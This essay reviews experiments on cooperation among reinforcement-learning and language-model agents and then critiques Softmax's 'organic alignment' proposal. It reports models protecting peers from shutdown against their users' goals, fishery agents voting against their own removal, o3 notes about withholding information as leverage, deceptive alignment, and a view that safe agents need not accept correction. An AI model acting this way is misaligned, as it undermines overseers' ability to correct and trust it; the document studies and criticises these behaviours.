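The method is a version of selection between groups, under unusually favourable conditions. All the players in a game had the same reward network, so their relatedness for that trait was in effect 1, and no player with a selfish network could exploit one with a generous network. Enforcement may also have contributed. Agents could give up 1 point to take 50 away from another player, so a group could punish members who didn't clean.

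McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, set the agents' inner rewards by hand, using a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It describes how a person wants to divide rewards between herself and others, from competitive through selfish to altruistic. In two games, agents that trained in groups with varied orientations learned better and more general policies than agents that trained with others like themselves. A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), stresses that an agent that can't adapt to unfamiliar partners will miss chances to cooperate. A shared reward may have this weakness, because agents trained only with partners who want exactly what they want may not learn how to deal with anyone else.

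### How much sharing do learning agents need?

These experiments showed that inner rewards could help, but they did not measure the minimum concern for others needed for cooperation. The 2025 study by Willis and colleagues measures that minimum by applying the self-interest level to games too complicated to solve on paper.

In one of its games, Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms. A red one gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a blue one gives 3 points to the other four agents to split. If every agent keeps a share s of its points and divides the rest equally among the others, the eater gets s from a red mushroom and 0.75(1 − s) from a blue one. On these points alone, it should prefer blue when s is below three-sevenths. But eating a mushroom also makes more of the same colour grow, so the value of each choice depends on what everyone else eats, and finding out which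 colour agents would choose at a given s required training them.

Willis and colleagues started with agents that kept all their points, and increased the number of players one at a time. In Commons Harvest, a game much like Harvest, groups of two to four did well. Groups of five to seven ate all the apples so quickly that none could grow back. An agent that takes an apple gets all the immediate benefit, and the larger the group, the smaller its share of the future loss.

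The researchers then made these selfish agents share more and more of their points. This is a hard test, because the agents had already learned to exploit one another. The table shows results from one of the two games with seven players.

| Share of its own points each agent kept | Average group total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 208 | 231 |
| 33% | 295 | 171 |
| 29% | 540 | 45 |
| 25% | 510 | 48 |
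| 22% | 524 | 30 |

The total nearly doubled, and the results became much more consistent, when agents kept 29% of their points instead of 33%. Sharing even more made no reliable difference. At 29%, an agent counts a point for another player as two-fifths of a point for itself. A fully shared reward would have left each agent only 14% of its points, so the agents reached their best total without sharing fully, though they still gave away 71%.

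The exact threshold is less certain than the jump in the table. Willis and colleagues trained only five groups from different random starting points. They also compared each total with the highest their agents had learned to reach, which may be well below the highest possible. A better learning method could raise that standard and change how much agents need to share to meet it.

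## Do language-model agents act for a common goal?

The agents in the last section learned from rewards. Researchers can direct an agent built on a large language model, a program trained to produce text, by writing a goal into its prompt. One sentence can give ten agents the same goal, but they don't always act on it, even when they would lose nothing by helping.

### When helping is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of the same model in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The agents held 100 pieces of information between them, such as sales figures and budgets. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four particular pieces. In every round, an agent could request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks without limit. An agent earned $10,000 for each finished task it submitted. It lost nothing by sending information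 and kept its own copy, and a public directory showed who had what. The researchers prompted every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others.

A selfish agent therefore had no reason either to share or to refuse. An agent that adopted the instructed goal had a reason to answer every request. It didn't need team reasoning to see this, because sending a correct piece could only help the total.

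A simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted tasks immediately completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that maximum and OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, but o3, a more capable OpenAI model, reached only 17%. Across eight models, performance correlated only weakly (0.16) with general ability, as measured by user votes on the website Chatbot Arena. Eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship in either direction, but the results for o3 and o3-mini show that more capable models don't always cooperate more.

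### Unwilling or unable?

A group may finish few tasks because its members withhold information or because they are bad at asking for it. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece of information and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, software answered every request and the agents only had to ask for pieces and submit tasks. The middle three columns show completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling.

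| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated | Requests answered when nothing was automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 108% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 88% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 66% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 60% |
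| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 77% |

(The figure of 108% includes information that nobody had requested.)

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when it only had to answer requests, so its main weakness was sending them. GPT-5-mini and o3 did well only when software answered requests for them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these two models and o3-mini could do the work but chose not to share.

That conclusion doesn't fit o3-mini very well. It answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated. When software took over the asking, it still answered 76.5%, but its output fell from 103 tasks to 35. Missing answers reduce output sharply because a task needs all four pieces. If an agent lacks all four and each arrives with a probability of 76.5%, it will have the full set only about a third of the time. But o3-mini also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had everything, compared with 95%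 without automation. Unwillingness to help can't explain this part of the fall, because an agent that fails to submit a finished task loses its own revenue.

The software sent requests every round to every agent that held a missing piece, so o3-mini may simply have handled so many messages badly. Varying the number of automatic requests would test this. The 95% figure is also uncertain, because a comparison of shorter and longer runs in the same paper gives 70.5% for what appear to be the same runs.

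The agents' private notes support a different explanation for each OpenAI model. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 notes for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found them in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1% of o3-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. The o3-mini groups nevertheless averaged only 27 tasks in the runs used for this analysis.

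One of o3's notes reads "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." But senders kept a copy of everything they sent, so o3 may have mistaken copying for a trade, and some of its apparent unwillingness to share may have been a misunderstanding. The notes are imperfect evidence of what caused the agents' choices, because the sample reply in the prompt put the note after the actions.

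### Clearer instructions and small payments

Yadav and colleagues then tried three ways to get the agents to complete more tasks. In one version, they told the agents the best policy, which was to request everything they needed, send whatever others requested and submit tasks immediately. In another, they paid an agent a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece it shared. In the third, they hid the other agents' revenues, public notices and the agent's own earlier notes. The table shows the average number of completed tasks.

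| Model | Original version | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sharing | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, but much of the improvement seems to have come from o3 finishing its own work. The share of completable tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%, while the share of requests it answered rose only from 60% to 69%. The higher output therefore doesn't by itself show that o3 had been indifferent to helping and was swayed by a small payment. The supposedly unwilling GPT-5-mini gained more from clear instructions than from payment. The bonus made little difference to the two best cooperators, so there is no clear sign that it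 crowded out their cooperation, as payment sometimes does in people.

Hiding information helped some models and may have hurt Claude Sonnet 4. The prompt placed the agents in a company and showed them a board with everyone's earnings in dollars, which could have suggested competition. This may explain why o3 and GPT-5-mini wrote about bargaining, which surprised Yadav and colleagues because the task involved no market. The researchers hid three kinds of information at once, so the experiment can't show whether the board was responsible.

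### Shutting down to revive another agent

Sharing information in this company involved no sacrifice. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), agents could help each other only by giving up energy they needed to keep running. The simulation had five agents, each using a different small model, and ran for 30 rounds. Agents used energy for all the text they produced, and a model with 9 billion parameters used 1.5 times as much energy as one with 4 billion for the same text. Agents gained 200, 500 or 800 units of energy for correctly answering an easy, medium or hard question. An agent with no energy left shut down, and could restart only if another agent donated some.

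Each agent was prompted to maximise its own energy in one version and the total energy of all five agents in the other. The table gives averages over five runs of each version.

| Model | Rounds active: own goal | Rounds active: group goal | Donations as a share of actions: group goal | Energy earned per unit spent: own goal | Energy earned per unit spent: group goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% | 1.39 | 0.71 |
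| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.36 |

None of the agents donated energy when their goal was to maximise their own. With the group goal, four did, and almost all the donations went to the two largest models, which kept running out of energy. Gemma shut down in two of the five runs and Qwen 3.5 4B in one, although neither had shut down when maximising its own energy.

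### Did the sacrifice serve the goal?

The donations probably lowered the total that the agents were supposed to maximise. Qwen 3.5 9B earned an average of 36 units for every 100 it spent, so spending a 100-unit donation from Gemma would lose 64 units on average. Gemma had earned 139 units for every 100 it spent when working for itself, and it answered no question in the rounds when it donated.

The donations also did little to keep the group running. The five agents' average numbers of active rounds add up to 109 with the selfish goal and 112 with the group goal, out of a possible 150. The larger agents gained about ten rounds between them, and the smaller ones lost about seven.

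With the group goal, no agent earned more energy than it spent. Hansen and colleagues attribute the donors' poor ratios partly to their donations, which suggests that the researchers counted donated energy as spent. If so, the ratios make the donors look more wasteful than they were, because donated energy stays in the group until the recipient uses it. Donations can't explain much of Nemotron's decline, because it rarely donated. It attempted more hard questions and often got them wrong.

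Hansen and colleagues think the donors were trying to preserve the group's ability to earn, which could be true even if a donation failed to do so. Their view fits a version of the simulation in which generating text used no more energy for large models than for small ones. No agent ran out of energy, and none donated, even with the group goal. Moving energy between two working agents leaves the total unchanged, so an agent that wanted a higher total had no reason to give. But an agent that simply tended to rescue others wouldn't have donated either, because no agent needed rescuing. Researchers could distinguish these motives by including an agent that can never earn anything and seeing whether the others still revive it.

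### Contributing when it can't help

Help for a shared purpose should stop when it can no longer advance that purpose. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In its game, six players each start with 40 units and may put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120, a catastrophe destroys everything the players have kept, with a probability they know in advance. Each player's equal share of the target is 20 units.

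When the risk is 90%, players who contribute nothing expect to keep 4 units each, while contributing an equal share leaves each of them with 20. When the risk is 10%, they expect to keep 36 if they contribute nothing, so contributing an equal share leaves the group worse off. Yet in groups of copies of one model, four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, which could only reduce what the group had.

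The original prompt said the group "must" reach the target and never told the players what to want, so the agents could have taken the target itself as their goal. But more neutral wording did not reduce contributions at zero risk. Telling each agent that only its own payoff mattered did reduce them for most models, though only GPT-5.6 Luna then went from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk. Several models could identify which strategy paid better at a given risk but hardly changed their contributions to match.

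Huynh and colleagues also placed each model among five scripted partners. When the partners never contributed, the group could not reach the target, but no model consistently kept its money. Two models continued to contribute in games whose outcome was already settled. Much of this generosity looks like a default, as did people's generosity when they gave nearly as much to computers as to other people.

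Not every model has this default. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) tested groups made up of copies of a single model, with no manager or communication. Claude cooperated 100% of the time, GPT-4o 99.7%, Gemini 96%, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen 0%. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contribute less to public goods than other models. We would expect this if they work out that keeping their money pays better. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, shared information more readily than any other model in the zero-cost experiment.

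### A lake that can feed only four

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a fishery that collapses if they catch too much. Prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did helped them preserve the fish. The models of that time are long out of date, but researchers still build on the simulation.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write and vote on laws for the fishery. He tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen 3.5 122B and Mistral Large 3. In the harshest version, the lake eventually yields only 28 fish a round. Each agent needs 7, so one of the five has to leave or starve unless they have savings.

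Agents often proposed laws that would remove a member, but across all versions they passed only 1.6% of the laws whose preview showed voters who would be removed. In seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to vote for a law they had proposed if it turned out to remove them. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own law 85% of the time when the law removed another agent and 3% of the time when it removed Qwen.

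This apparent self-preservation was easy to change. Rehm held one removal law fixed and added different short notes to the ballot. The share of agents that approved their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on the note. Notes about duty to the community made agents much more willing to remove themselves but had a smaller effect on their willingness to remove others. The notes mattered far less when fish were plentiful, so the agents were responding to the group's need as well as to the wording.

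In the harshest version, extended reasoning also raised the share of groups that survived without anyone starving from 1 in 40 to 11 in 40, always by removing members. Starting with 100 units in a common treasury also saved 11 groups, but ten of these kept all five members. The agents given a treasury rarely proposed removing anyone, so they seem to have treated sacrifice as a last resort.

### Does rivalry make teams cooperate?

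Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether competition between groups increases cooperation, as some researchers believe it does among people. Two teams of three agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. All six agents in a tournament used the same small model.

| Whom agents played | What the prompt told them to maximise | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 reasoning | Cogito 14B |
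|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without teams | Own score | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Only the rival team | Team's score | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Teammates and rivals | Own and team's score | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when they played both teammates and rivals, and they cooperated mainly with teammates. Tonini and Galke see this as evidence that rivalry and repeated play work together to increase cooperation. But their experiment changed the instructed goal along with the opponents. An agent pursuing a high team score should cooperate with a teammate anyway, because mutual cooperation earns the pair 6 points, more than any other outcome, so rivalry may have added nothing. A clearer test would keep the goal the same and vary only whether there is another team to beat.

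The agents didn't know whom they were facing in the first round of each match, and Qwen3 and Phi-4 still cooperated most in the mixed tournament. But two of each agent's five opponents there were teammates, so an agent could have cooperated in the hope of meeting one. Cogito, which did worst on questions about the game, cooperated most when it faced only rivals, which is hard to explain if it was acting for its team.

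### Is the group more than its members?

Agents that share a goal can still get in each other's way. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave ten GPT-4.1 agents a hidden number that their guesses had to add up to. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the size of their group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too high" by lowering their guesses by 10, the total falls by 100 and may now be too low. They do better if some make large changes and others keep their guesses the same.

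Riedl wanted to measure whether such a group acts as a whole. Imagine a lamp that is on only when exactly one of two switches is up. Looking at one switch tells you nothing about the lamp, but looking at both tells you everything. Information that exists only in the combination is called *synergy*. One of Riedl's tests computes

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

Here V is the group's error, Xₖ is the guess of agent k, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. S is positive when the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each agent's guess provides separately. If the guesses carry overlapping information, the sum counts the overlap more than once, so S can be negative even when there is synergy.

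Riedl ran 200 groups with a plain prompt, 200 in which each agent had an invented personality, and 200 in which agents also had to think about what the others might do. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed this test individually at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence for synergy comes from pooling the groups. The prompt to think about other agents had a clearer effect on another measure, as the guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error only with that prompt. More groups also developed stable differences between members with it.

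Even so, the three kinds of group were about equally successful. Across all three, groups that combined synergy with overlapping information did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this to mean that coordination needs both a common direction and different roles. The prompt's indirect effect on success through synergy was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). Riedl found broadly similar patterns in Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate.

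Riedl warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, since very simple systems can have it. Synergy isn't a sign of shared purpose either. The lamp's two switches have it without having a goal, and ten agents devoted to a common goal may lack it if they all make the same guess.

### Is an instructed goal a shared purpose?

A goal can be an agent's own even if someone else supplied it. Soldiers get their objectives from officers, and some come to care about them. With the group goal, Gemma acted as though it cared about the group's payoff, which is one of the four things people mean by a shared purpose. But a single sentence in the prompt raised its giving from nothing to 29% of its actions. We don't know whether it would still act this way after a conflicting instruction or a long run of failures.

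None of these experiments shows that the agents had a joint commitment. Each agent received the goal in its own prompt, much as each of Searle's graduates decided separately to help humanity. To test for a joint commitment, researchers could let agents agree on a plan and then privately give one a reason to abandon it. An agent that treated the plan as binding would tell the others before leaving, as the three-year-olds often did and as Levesque and colleagues require of their drivers.

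*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect other models from shutdown although nobody had told them to. This shows that models can act for another agent's benefit against the goal a user gave them, but it doesn't show why. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the researchers' suggestions that the models may be copying human patterns, avoiding harm to others or showing something like solidarity. Only solidarity would involve a group, and a model could want to protect another model without sharing a purpose with it.

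Even if hundreds of agents joined an effort that nobody had assigned to them, they might not share a purpose. Each might have joined because it expected the result to help with its own task, which would be common interest. It would be better evidence of a shared purpose if agents that already had what they needed kept working until the others had it too.

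## Could people and AI systems be aligned the way cells in a body are?

Most AI alignment researchers try to make a system do what its developer or user intends, or follow written principles. Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming service Twitch and was interim chief executive of OpenAI, thinks this approach will eventually fail. He started Softmax with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin to study *organic alignment*, in which people and AI systems that depend on each other come to share the goal of making their group flourish. One of their main examples is the cells in a body.

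### The case for organic alignment

In April 2025, Softmax defined alignment between individuals as sharing fundamental goals. Liver cells and muscle cells do different work from day to day, but in Softmax's view they share the deeper goal of the organism's flourishing. They came to share it by depending on one another and specialising, which produced a new individual whose goals aren't a simple sum of its parts' goals. Softmax thinks that packs, families and nations form in the same way.

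The company hopes to reproduce the process with learning agents. Small groups would first learn to align in simple game worlds. Each successful group would then act as one larger agent and learn to align with other such agents. After enough rounds, the agents could join groups with people.

Softmax contrasts this with "hierarchical" alignment, in which a person or a set of rules controls the AI. Control fails when the person or the rules are wrong, and Softmax thinks this becomes more likely as the AI becomes smarter. Control would therefore work best on weak systems, which need it least. An organically aligned agent should get better at aligning itself as it becomes more capable.

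### What Softmax has built

Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes the company's first test, a set of games. In Cogs vs Clips, agents run a colony on an asteroid, where they gather resources, manage energy and defend their work against a hostile swarm. They can communicate only through movement and a few emoji-like signals, and the team gets one score.

Softmax puts each agent in random teams to find out which agents make their teams do better. If teams average 50 points overall but 58 when they include a particular agent, that agent is probably a good teammate. Random teams matter because an agent that has only worked with copies of itself may be useless to other agents.

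But the benchmark gives the agents a shared reward, so they have a common interest from the start. A high score shows that an agent can coordinate, but not whether it would help without that reward. Softmax says its long-term plans include games with human players and games in which agents have to develop shared goals.

According to Softmax's *CoGames*, the benchmark had only one game. Softmax has since replaced that software with a platform called Coworld, as *cogames* records, and Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* now advertises leagues in which people and their coding agents compete. Softmax's *Division standings* still lists Cogs vs Clips, along with a version of the board game Catan and a game called Cogsul, in which agents trade, negotiate and elect a consul who taxes everyone and divides the proceeds. Only the richest player wins Cogsul, so an agent that helps another is probably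 doing so in return for a vote or a favour. The leagues may teach agents to deal with others, but games like Cogsul reward exchange.

By late 2026, Softmax's *Essays and research* listed essays but no experimental papers. Chris Lakin's *Alignment First, Intelligence Later* gives the fullest early description of Softmax's simulations. It reports that small virtual agents tended to discover stable roles and to align towards a greater whole, but it includes no data, and Softmax had funded Lakin's research. Even stable roles would be weak evidence of a shared goal, since the two salespeople in the team-theory example did best in different roles simply because of how the profits worked out.

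Softmax has built environments to study cooperation among agents. But it has not published evidence that agents adopted their group's flourishing as a goal, that aligned groups became larger agents, or that either would make an AI system safer for people.

### Does depending on each other create a shared goal?

Interdependence is a form of common interest, and Softmax's argument works only if it turns into something more. A baker and a miller have specialised roles and depend on each other, but they can do business for forty years without caring about each other, and the baker may switch if a cheaper miller opens next door.

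The generators on an electricity grid meet total demand without having that as a goal, and the cells of a body may serve the organism in much the same way. If so, bodies are evidence that parts can work for a whole without sharing its goal, which is nearly the opposite of what Softmax concludes from them.

The order of events in biology is also different, because cells first stayed together in groups of close relatives and specialised later. Specialisation made the cells more dependent on the group, but it didn't create the relatedness that made sacrifice worthwhile. Softmax also argues for organic alignment on the grounds that evolution arrived at it so often. But natural selection can't draw up a design in advance, so the fact that it didn't use one is little evidence about whether engineers should.

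### From small groups to large ones

Cooperation that works in a small group may fail in a larger one. In the apple-harvesting game described earlier, selfish learning agents did well in groups of up to four, but groups of five or more stripped the orchard. Softmax wants each aligned group to become a single agent before the next step, which would keep the number of players small. This plan depends heavily on whether a group can become a single agent. Few lineages whose cells live in groups have completed that change, and human societies haven't.

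Alignment within groups also doesn't improve relations between them. A lion's cells cooperate almost perfectly, which makes the lion more dangerous to a zebra. In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, Shear proposes that AI systems should develop genuine care for their local communities. But communities compete, and an agent devoted to one town might divert a river away from the next town.

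### Which features of a body carry over?

Cooperation among the cells in a body depends on common descent, growth from a single cell, a shared fate and enforcement. Some of these conditions have counterparts among copies of one AI model, which all have the same *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Fewer have counterparts between AI systems and people.

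| In a body | Among copies of one model | Between AI systems and people |
|---|---|---|
| Cells descend from one egg and have nearly identical genes | Copies start with identical weights | No common descent |
| Each new body starts from one cell, which separates cheats from the cells they exploit | New copies start from one file, usually without what other copies picked up at work | No counterpart |
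| Cells pass on their genes only through the body | Developers decide which models to copy | Each could in principle continue without the other |
| Immune cells destroy many cells that multiply when they shouldn't | Copies can monitor each other but may share the same faults | People can restrict an AI system or shut it down if they notice a problem in time |

Natural selection favours sacrifice among clones, which have a relatedness of 1. Copies of a model have identical weights, but no comparable process has selected models for how much one copy helps another. Whether copies help each other depends on what their training and instructions lead them to pursue.

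Copies of the same model can easily have opposed goals. Suppose a buyer and a seller each use a copy to negotiate over a house. Both copies have the instruction "get the best price for your client", but a lower price helps the buyer at the seller's expense. Even a common goal may not be enough, since the ten copies of o3 in the imaginary company had one and still finished few tasks.

The single start carries over better, since all copies of a model come from one file, much as all the cells in a body come from one egg. If a copy picks up a bad habit during a long task, the habit usually disappears when the task ends, unless the copy has saved it in a memory that other copies use. But a fault in the original file is in every copy. A body that grows from a faulty egg dies and other bodies take its place, whereas a developer may have given the faulty model to millions of people.

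A closer biological comparison for people and AI systems is the mitochondrion and its host cell, which are unrelated but can't reproduce without each other. AI systems still need people to supply electricity, make chips and repair machines, but developers are trying to automate more and more work. If they succeed, people could come to need the systems more than the systems need them.

### Does control have to fail?

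In the discussion that followed *Alignment First, Intelligence Later*, one commenter objected that agents trained in simulated worlds would not follow a precise specification or accept correction. Someone giving Softmax's view agreed and said this was intentional. They argued that any fixed specification of goodness is a model of goodness, and that every model breaks down in situations sufficiently unlike those it was made for. A superintelligent system would meet such situations all the time. They considered obedience no safer, because people sometimes want bad things or express good wishes badly, and a powerful obedient system would carry out their mistakes. They concluded that an AI can be safe only if it sees itself as part of human civilisation and endorses this on reflection.

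The first half of this argument also counts against organic alignment. An agent that cares about the flourishing of a group needs some idea of what flourishing is. It learned that idea in particular circumstances, and the idea can fail in new ones, just as a written rule can. People can at least read a written rule and object to it.

Softmax's answer is to keep learning. In *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay for the company, Agarwal (2026) compares alignment to a marriage, which would fail if the couple stuck to their vows exactly as they understood them on the first day. Agarwal argues that an aligned AI should stay open to correction by people, institutions and later generations, whose values also change. This is a reasonable aim, but it brings back part of what Softmax wanted to replace, because an agent that accepts correction needs some way to decide whose corrections count and when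 it must accept one it thinks is wrong.

The commenter who raised the objection replied that an AI could endorse its values on reflection and still follow a specification and accept correction. People who want to be reliable do something similar when they keep a promise that has become inconvenient. If an AI can do both, developers can build one that cares and still keep control over it, just as a hospital can hire nurses who care about patients and still lock its drug cabinet.

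The claim that smarter agents align themselves better also confuses ability with motive. An agent that understands its teammates well can help or deceive them more effectively.

### What a shared solution looks like

Agarwal uses an online poll to illustrate the skill that Softmax wants to train. Everyone privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives; otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Pressing red keeps you safe whatever the others do, and if everyone presses red, everyone survives. Caring about the others hardly changes the calculation, because your vote can save them only if the other votes are split almost evenly.

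A group choosing a common plan would have to allow for mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people adopt a plan, but each has a 5% chance of pressing the wrong button. If the plan is to press red, about 50 people press blue and die, whereas if the plan is to press blue, about 50 press red and nobody dies. Blue is the better plan because it tolerates mistakes, but only if people can count on the others to follow it, since if only 499 press blue, all 499 die.

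Agarwal reports that language models often choose blue when they answer quickly and red when they reason at length, though he warns that small changes in wording alter the answers. He suspects that training on mathematics and programming teaches models to look for the best individual action in a fixed problem. To correct this, he proposes training agents among other agents, in settings where bargaining, reputation and public goods have real effects.

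This proposal is more modest than the one Softmax made in 2025. Agarwal wants norms that don't require everyone to be a saint, and wants reputation, audits and institutions to keep agents in check. Agents would then cooperate in return for a good reputation or because an audit forces them to. They might be safe to live with, but they could cooperate without adopting the group's flourishing as a goal.

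### Cancers and coups

Shear accepts that organic alignment will sometimes fail. In an exchange on Twitter, he compared its failures to cancer and those of hierarchical alignment to coups. Whoever captures the top of a hierarchy controls everything below, so a failure may be rare but total. An organically aligned group has no such position, but every agent has to keep aligning itself and any of them can go wrong at any time, so failures should be frequent and start small. Shear counts endless growth as one of these failures, and in his view an AI that tries to become the single power in the world has already turned cancerous.

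A critic asked whether this would work if attacking became much easier than defending. Shear replied that a body needs both cells that try to stay aligned and an immune system for when they fail. The critic answered that the immune system might then give a false sense of security.

A modest drop in the defence's success rate can let many more faulty agents escape. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents go wrong each year. If the other agents stop 99.9% of them, about one escapes every ten years. If attackers improve and the defence stops only 90%, ten escape every year.

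The calculation also assumes that agents fail independently. If all 10,000 are copies of one model and the fault is in their weights, the average could still be 100 failures a year, but it might come from a 1% chance each year that all of them fail at once. That would be much more like a coup than a cancer, because the failure would include the agents that were supposed to catch the others.

Bodies also benefit from defences against cancer that natural selection improved over hundreds of millions of years, as animals with weaker defences died and others took their place. A society of people and AI systems would lack this advantage, because human civilisation has no rivals to replace it if its defences fail.

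### Parasites and purges

A commenter on Lakin's post raised two objections about groups that work well together and still do terrible things. The first was that organically aligned AI systems might come to see people as parasites on the larger whole instead of useful parts of it. The second was that the ways people align have produced leaders such as Stalin and Mao. The commenter could find nothing by Softmax that mentioned either risk. Agarwal later conceded part of the point, writing that cooperative life has also produced cancers, arms races, mass slavery and factory farming, and that an arms race among many AI agents might make them learn sooner to defect and hide their motives.

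Softmax could answer the first objection that an agent that truly cares about people won't abandon them when they stop being useful. In a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025), Shear says that AI should care about us as we naturally care about each other. People do look after parents who can no longer do anything for them. But Softmax expects care to grow out of interdependence, so it has to explain why care would last when the dependence ends. Agents that keep learning could unlearn care that no longer benefits them, just as natural selection would weaken a bird's habit of feeding any chick in its nest if most of those chicks were cuckoos. Researchers could test this by training agents to rely on a partner, removing the need for the partner, and measuring how long the agents keep helping it.

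The commenter compares Stalin and Mao to deceptively aligned AI systems, which appear to share a group's goals until they have enough power to drop them. That may describe some leaders, but many of their followers were sincere and made sacrifices for the cause, including some who took part in killing. Stronger commitment to the group would have made those followers more dangerous. Shear's contrast doesn't cover this case, because nobody in it has seized power from the group or turned against it.

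### Are the parts expendable?

A developing nematode worm loses about 12% of its body cells to programmed death, and we have no reason to feel sorry for those cells. But a society that killed the same share of its citizens for the good of the whole would be monstrous, however well the rest lived afterwards.

Philosophers call the principle at stake the *separateness of persons*. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism goes wrong by treating a society's choices like those of one person. If you have a tooth out today to avoid pain next year, you benefit from your own suffering, but if the state harms you to benefit your neighbour, you are not compensated. Robert Nozick added that there are only individual people with their own lives, and no social entity that bears the loss for its own greater good.

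Softmax claims that the "we" of the cells becomes an "I". If a group of people and AI systems became one individual in the full sense, sacrificing a member would be more like pulling a tooth. But acting as a unit isn't enough for that. A company can do so, and an employee who dies in its warehouse still loses her whole life. As long as members have their own experiences and plans, they have claims that a liver cell doesn't.

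The reply in the discussion of Lakin's post partly accounts for this, because the agent it calls for would care about the whole and also its parts, including itself. A body looks after its parts too, but only while they are useful. People usually want a limit on what anyone may do to them that holds even when the group would gain from crossing it. Sugden's version of team reasoning includes such a limit, because each member must do better than she could guarantee herself alone. Agarwal's hope for agents that find ways for everyone to win is closer to Sugden's theory than to the comparison with a body.

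People can also leave most groups, whereas a muscle cell can't leave the body. The more closely a society resembled a body, the less its members could do if it treated them badly. The same concern applies to AI systems if any turn out to have interests, and Shear has warned that treating such a system as a tool could be catastrophic.

### Who decides what the whole is for?

Nobody chose the purpose of a body, but a society of people and AI systems would have to settle what counts as flourishing, and its members would disagree. Agarwal describes a young cousin who thought parents should need a licence, with obvious rules such as not beating their children. He points out that a century ago, many people thought it obvious that good parents did beat their children. He concludes that an AI should stay connected to the process by which people argue over and revise their values.

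Any such process still needs rules about who takes part. Suppose a town of 1,000 people admits an AI system as a member, and the system's owner runs 2,000 copies of it. If each copy has a vote, the owner may control the town. If all the copies share one vote, someone has to decide when two agents count as the same member, which gets harder as the copies learn different things. If AI systems have no vote, people set the purpose and the arrangement is hierarchical again.

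### Agents made of agents

Others besides Softmax are looking for a theory of groups that act as agents. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* puts the company in the same research area as Jan Kulveit and Richard Ngo, among others, and estimates that the area has the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers.

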